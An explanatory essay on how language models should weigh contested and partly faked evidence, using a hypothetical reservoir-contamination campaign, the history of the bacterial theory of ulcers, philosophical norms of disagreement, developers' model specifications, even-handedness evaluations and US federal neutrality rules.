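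Outsiders can check very little of this now. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that many recent ones described their filters vaguely or not at all. Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers document the data they exclude, and Stranisci and colleagues want word lists to come with figures on how often they flag different groups. Publishing the audit's test documents would help campaigns evade the filter, but a developer could release the error rates for each view and let independent auditors see the documents in private.

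## What a model should say on contested questions

After cleaning and weighting a corpus, a developer still has to decide what the model should say when somebody asks about the reservoir. The user may want to know whether the water is contaminated, what people in the town think, or whether anyone faked the apparent support for one side, and the same thousand pages support a different answer to each question.

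### Three answers from one corpus

Suppose investigators find that the firm invented 70 of the 100 residents who called the water contaminated. The other 30 are real and wrote separately. The opposing side consists of the 850 unchecked reprints of the press release and 50 separate texts by real people.

| Question | Answer the corpus supports | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Is the water contaminated? | Probably not, with a chance of about 23% | Taking 10% from the page count |
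| Who thinks so? | 30 of the 80 people who wrote separately, though they may not be typical of the town | Counting reprints or invented residents as people |
| Did anyone fake support? | Yes, on 70 of the 100 pages calling the water contaminated | Treating this as a verdict on the water |

The 23% is based on the earlier assumptions of a likelihood ratio of 2 for each report and a correlation of 0.1 between errors on the same side. The 30 residents count as about 7.7 independent sources and multiply the odds of contamination by about 207. The 50 other writers and the press release together multiply the odds of safety by about 710. Starting from even odds, the final odds are 3.4 to 1 in favor of safety. One laboratory result with a likelihood ratio of 20 for contamination would raise the 23% to 85%.

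To say who holds a view, a model needs to specify a population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use "distributional pluralism" to mean the aim of matching the share of a particular population that gives each answer. They warn that a model can match the overall shares and still misrepresent everyone. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour a policy, a model that swaps the two figures still gets the total of 50% right. Similarly, a model could report the town's overall opinion correctly while attributing the villagers' view to the people upstream.

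A developer who deletes the 70 invented pages should keep the investigators' findings in the corpus, or the model may lack the evidence to tell users that the campaign happened.

### When support turns out to be fake

Before the investigation, a reader who believed all 100 residents were real would have put the chance of contamination at about 45%. Learning that 70 were fake should lower that estimate to 23%, because the reader had given the firm's pages undeserved weight. The firm's dishonesty is not a reason to lower it further, since the 30 real residents know as much about their water as they did before.

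Bayes' rule makes the condition explicit:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the independent evidence × P(fakery | claim true) / P(fakery | claim false)

If the firm would have invented residents whether or not the water was contaminated, the last fraction is 1, and only the independent evidence matters.

Judging which reports are independent takes some care. If ten of the real residents began to blame the water only after reading the invented complaints, their reports partly depend on those complaints and should count for less as evidence about the water, though they still count fully as opinions.

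Investigators also have to check both sides for fakes. If another firm had written 40 of the 50 separate pages calling the water safe and nobody had checked, the reader would still put the chance of contamination at 23%. Removing those fakes as well would raise it to about 73%.

One objection is that campaigns with plenty of real support rarely need to fake it, so fakery suggests that few people hold the view, which is some evidence that the view is false. This reasoning can be right and the effect still small. Suppose a campaign claiming that the water is contaminated would fake support 40% of the time if few residents agreed and 20% of the time if many did. Suppose also that the chance of few residents agreeing is 50% if the water is contaminated and 70% if it is clean. The probability of fakery is then 30% if the water is contaminated and 34% if it is clean, so discovering fakery lowers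 the probability of contamination only from 50% to 47%.

Even that small effect disappears if the reader already knows how many real residents complained. In this example, the fakery is evidence about the water only because it suggests how much real support exists, and a direct count measures that better. Lowering the 23% again because of the fakery would count the shortage of real support twice.

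The objection is much stronger when the people faking support would have had better evidence if their claim were true. For example, a water company that tests its water daily could publish the results. If it would invent satisfied customers 10% of the time when its results were good and 40% of the time when they were bad, discovering the invented customers would multiply the odds of contamination by 4.

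Faked support is weak evidence against a view when outsiders do the faking. The operation against American data centres, for example, promoted a view that most Americans surveyed already held. The evidence is also weak when both sides fake support, as they did in the net neutrality comments, or when real supporters are afraid to speak. If models counted fakery against a view, its opponents could fake support for it badly and wait to be exposed.

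Some models overreact to weaker information than this. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected even true claims when given a note that three reports had a single source. It would be better to tell the user that a firm fabricated many of the complaints, that 30 real residents also reported problems, and that the remaining evidence makes contamination unlikely but worth testing for. The model should mention fakery only when it has good evidence, because an unfounded accusation would discredit sincere people.

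### Norms for disagreement

Philosophers, encyclopedia editors and AI researchers have proposed different rules for handling disagreement. A useful test is to apply these rules to a case in which a sincere minority turned out to be right.

In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported in *The Lancet* in 1984 that they had found curved bacteria in the stomachs of 58 of 100 patients, including almost all of those with ulcers. This did not prove that the bacteria caused ulcers, because they might have been growing on tissue already damaged. In a trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who had got rid of them. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in 1994,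 and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Conciliation is the view that when two people who are equally likely to be right disagree, each should move towards the other's opinion. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that if they have been equally reliable in the past, each should become about as confident in the other's figure as in their own. Adam Elga generalises the rule in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argues that your confidence that you are right should equal the chance of being right that you would have given yourself in this kind of disagreement before you considered the question.

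A model that treated every specialist in 1984 as an equal and independent judge would have given the bacterial theory almost no chance. Elga's rule doesn't have to produce that result, because it takes into account the circumstances of the disagreement. Marshall and Warren had examined the tissue, while most specialists had not and had probably learned the acid theory from similar textbooks. Invented residents have no judgment to defer to, so a model following the rule would give them no weight once someone exposed them.

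Elga also accepts that people in moral and political disputes often have reason not to treat their opponents as equals, because they disagree about so many related matters. A model that applied this carelessly could dismiss a minority just for holding a consistent set of unpopular views.

Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that conciliation gives too little weight to the evidence itself. If the evidence justifies 20% confidence and two people judge it at 20% and 80%, splitting the difference moves both to 50%, even though one of them had read it correctly. Kelly thinks people should consider both the original evidence and other people's judgments of it. In 1984, this approach would have favoured taking the bacteria seriously and running a trial. It is risky for a language model because the model's own reading of the evidence comes from the corpus, where the majority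 has written most of the explanations.

Other norms concern what to present rather than what to believe. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth, and that even a false one keeps people from holding the accepted view as a mere prejudice. Mill thought people should hear arguments "from persons who actually believe them", which is a good reason to keep pages by people who sincerely hold minority views in a corpus instead of relying on their opponents' summaries. A model following Mill would have presented the bacterial theory in 1984. But a model can't use Mill's argument to judge how likely the theory is, or to decide which of a hundred other minority theories to leave out of a short answer.

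Wikipedia's rule of due weight supplies a way to choose, by giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Editors follow guidance from co-founder Jimmy Wales that a significant minority view should have prominent supporters who are easy to name. The rule excludes the views of tiny minorities even when they are true. It would have given the bacterial theory of ulcers no place before Marshall and Warren published, a brief mention afterwards, and most of the article by the mid-1990s. Due weight follows expert opinion by design, so it can't help a model recognise that a minority is right before the experts do. It resists faked popularity unless the campaign gets into sources that editors consider reliable.

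Wu and Bodhwani describe another aim, Overton pluralism. A model following it presents the range of views that people support and can defend, without necessarily saying how common each one is. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. The approach suits questions of value, such as whether cleaner pipes are worth higher bills. It depends heavily on who decides which views are defensible, because a range based on a poll of doctors in 1983 might have left out the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. It can also mislead people about settled facts, since a model that listed bacteria and stress as two reasonable theories today would understate the evidence for bacteria.

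Wu and Bodhwani could classify 29 papers by aim and population. Four of these dealt with Overton pluralism, and all four examined a population as a whole. None tested whether a model covered the range of views within a particular country or subgroup, so there is little evidence about how well models present disagreement within minorities.

These norms conflict less if a model keeps its answers to the three questions separate. In 1984 it could have said that most specialists blamed ulcers on acid and stress, that two researchers had found bacteria in almost all the ulcer patients they examined, and that a trial of antibiotics could show whether the bacteria were the cause. That answer would have correctly described the evidence and the state of opinion without predicting which side would prove right.

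### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to favour the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. On most moral questions, models were to give context without taking a side, but they were to clearly call genocide and slavery wrong. When several views were significant, models were to present the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

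A view's acceptance does not always match the evidence for it, as happened with ulcers. This instruction does not specify which should count for more, or how a model should judge acceptance. If the model goes by how often a view appears in its training data, a campaign can gain attention for its view by planting pages.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is a default that users and developers can override only with explicit instructions. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, through system messages, the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user repeats a campaign's claim as if it were an accepted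 fact.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. It reorganises the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, reports that it keeps objectivity as the default and that models should not guess which viewpoint a user would prefer. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

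Anthropic's equivalent document is Claude's constitution. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) cites the constitution's principle that Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. Anthropic trains Claude to do this and repeats the instruction in the system messages on its website. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

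Equal depth and proportionate attention are different standards. Equal depth is appropriate when one user wants the best case for a new reservoir and another wants the best case against it. On a factual question with one well-supported answer, equal depth would give a fringe theory as much space as the evidence against it. Neither standard, as the companies state it, covers what a model should do when part of a view's support turns out to be fake.

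### What evaluations measure

Anthropic tests even-handedness by giving models prompts that express views from across the political spectrum. A model scores poorly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. These results are good evidence that the models treat opposing views similarly, but two equally thorough answers can both omit a view that neither side holds.

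OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation looked for other faults, which *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* lists as expressing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language, and covering contested topics one-sidedly. The article objects that OpenAI never defined bias. Each of these faults is worth measuring, but without a definition it is hard to say what a low score would rule out.

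A model can avoid taking sides and still present a narrow range of views. *POW* (2025) tested which political positions models would argue for. Most models leaned left and liberal by default, and most were unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian positions or for liberal positions with right-wing economics. Newer Llama models covered a wider range than older ones, up to about half of the political map. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models that covered more of the legitimate viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. A developer who rewarded only neutral-sounding answers could therefore produce a model that omits more views.

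A model can discuss both sides of a question and still firmly favour one answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave models medical cases in which ethical values conflicted. The models scored 0.86 out of 1 for discussing values on both sides, but their recommendations remained highly consistent. The recommendations may have been well founded, but a user who saw only the balanced discussion would not know how firmly the model favoured one choice.

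Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measured how models handle documents that contradict one another. They split each answer into separate claims and compared every claim with every document. A claim counted as conflicted if at least one document supported it and at least one contradicted it. On 100 controversial topics, between 51% and 54% of the claims in reports by GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B were conflicted. Asking the models to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered the share of conflicted claims by less than two percentage points. More detailed instructions raised Qwen3's share to 56%.

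The measure probably exaggerates the problem. If a model writes that one source calls the water safe and another calls it contaminated, the program may split the sentence into two claims and mark both as conflicted, even though the sentence describes the disagreement fairly. The measure also gives every document equal weight, so one fabricated page could make a well-supported claim count as conflicted.

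Telling models about the conflicts helped on a test of common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% when it could revise its answers. Where the program had detected a conflict, the model corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed only 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. Liu and colleagues describe one failure in which a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After reviewing the conflict, the model changed its answer to match several authoritative-looking pages that said chewing was illegal too.

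Models may also judge some communities' testimony by a different standard. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, invented a river village where one forecaster had been right about the water level in 18 weeks out of 20 and another in 10. Five of the six models were more willing to believe the better forecaster about hidden natural causes, such as goat pens causing a fever, but almost no more willing to believe the same person's spiritual explanations. They also trusted the forecaster less about natural causes if the forecaster credited a river spirit for the predictions. Some caution about the forecaster's method is reasonable, but the forecasts were just as accurate. A model like this could give too little weight to a villager's correct report of dead fish because the villager explains them in religious terms.

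None of these evaluations tests what a model does when given evidence that one side faked some of its support. A developer could give a model independent evidence, then add fake pages and a reliable report exposing them. The model's final answer should match its answer from the independent evidence alone. Repeating the test with the fakes on the other side would show whether the model treats both sides alike.

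### Official demands for neutrality

The US federal government now requires the models it buys to be neutral. President Trump signed the order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, in July 2025, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply it. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

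Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add these requirements to their purchasing rules. They may ask a vendor for the results of its bias tests, including tests that compare answers to pairs of political prompts. The requirements apply to models that agencies buy, not to what chatbots tell the public, although a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may prefer to train it only once. The requirements expire in December 2027 unless the Office extends them. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a procurement letter that covers both principles.

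The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has also drafted standard contract terms. In August, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations asked the agency to remove the neutrality clause, which was still in the draft. They argued that the draft doesn't explain how to measure terms such as "objectivity", and that it lets the government use its own benchmarks to judge compliance. A company judged not to comply could lose its contract and have to pay to shut the system down.

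The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is sensible, but neutrality is harder to apply to the question of who faked support, because the correct answer may embarrass one party more than the other. If one side invented 70 residents and the other invented none, a model would be wrong to describe both campaigns as equally suspect, even though that would sound neutral.

### What fine-tuning cannot restore

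Developers mostly teach these norms through fine-tuning, where a model can learn from examples and feedback to name both sides, hedge, avoid loaded words and give each view similar space. The arguments it presents come from earlier training, the fine-tuning examples, or documents it can consult while answering.

Suppose a filter had removed every page in which the villagers described dead fish near an old drainage pipe. If asked for the strongest case that the water is contaminated, a fine-tuned model could still draw on general knowledge to write three fluent paragraphs about ageing pipes and companies that hide bad results. But it could not work out that people had seen dead fish beside a particular pipe, because somebody has to report an observation like that. Similarly, a model trained only on text from before Warren's discovery might have suggested that an infection could cause ulcers,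 but it could not have known what was in the biopsies.

Feedback is unlikely to reveal the gap. Raters, whether people or models, can reward only what the model writes, and those who have never heard of the pipe will not notice that an answer leaves it out. A balanced answer with generic arguments could score well on an even-handedness test while omitting the villagers' best evidence. Commercial models also answer questions about governments differently in different languages, which suggests that fine-tuning may fail to even out what a model did learn.

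A developer who knows what is missing can add the villagers' accounts to later training or let the model find them through search, but only if someone kept the pages.
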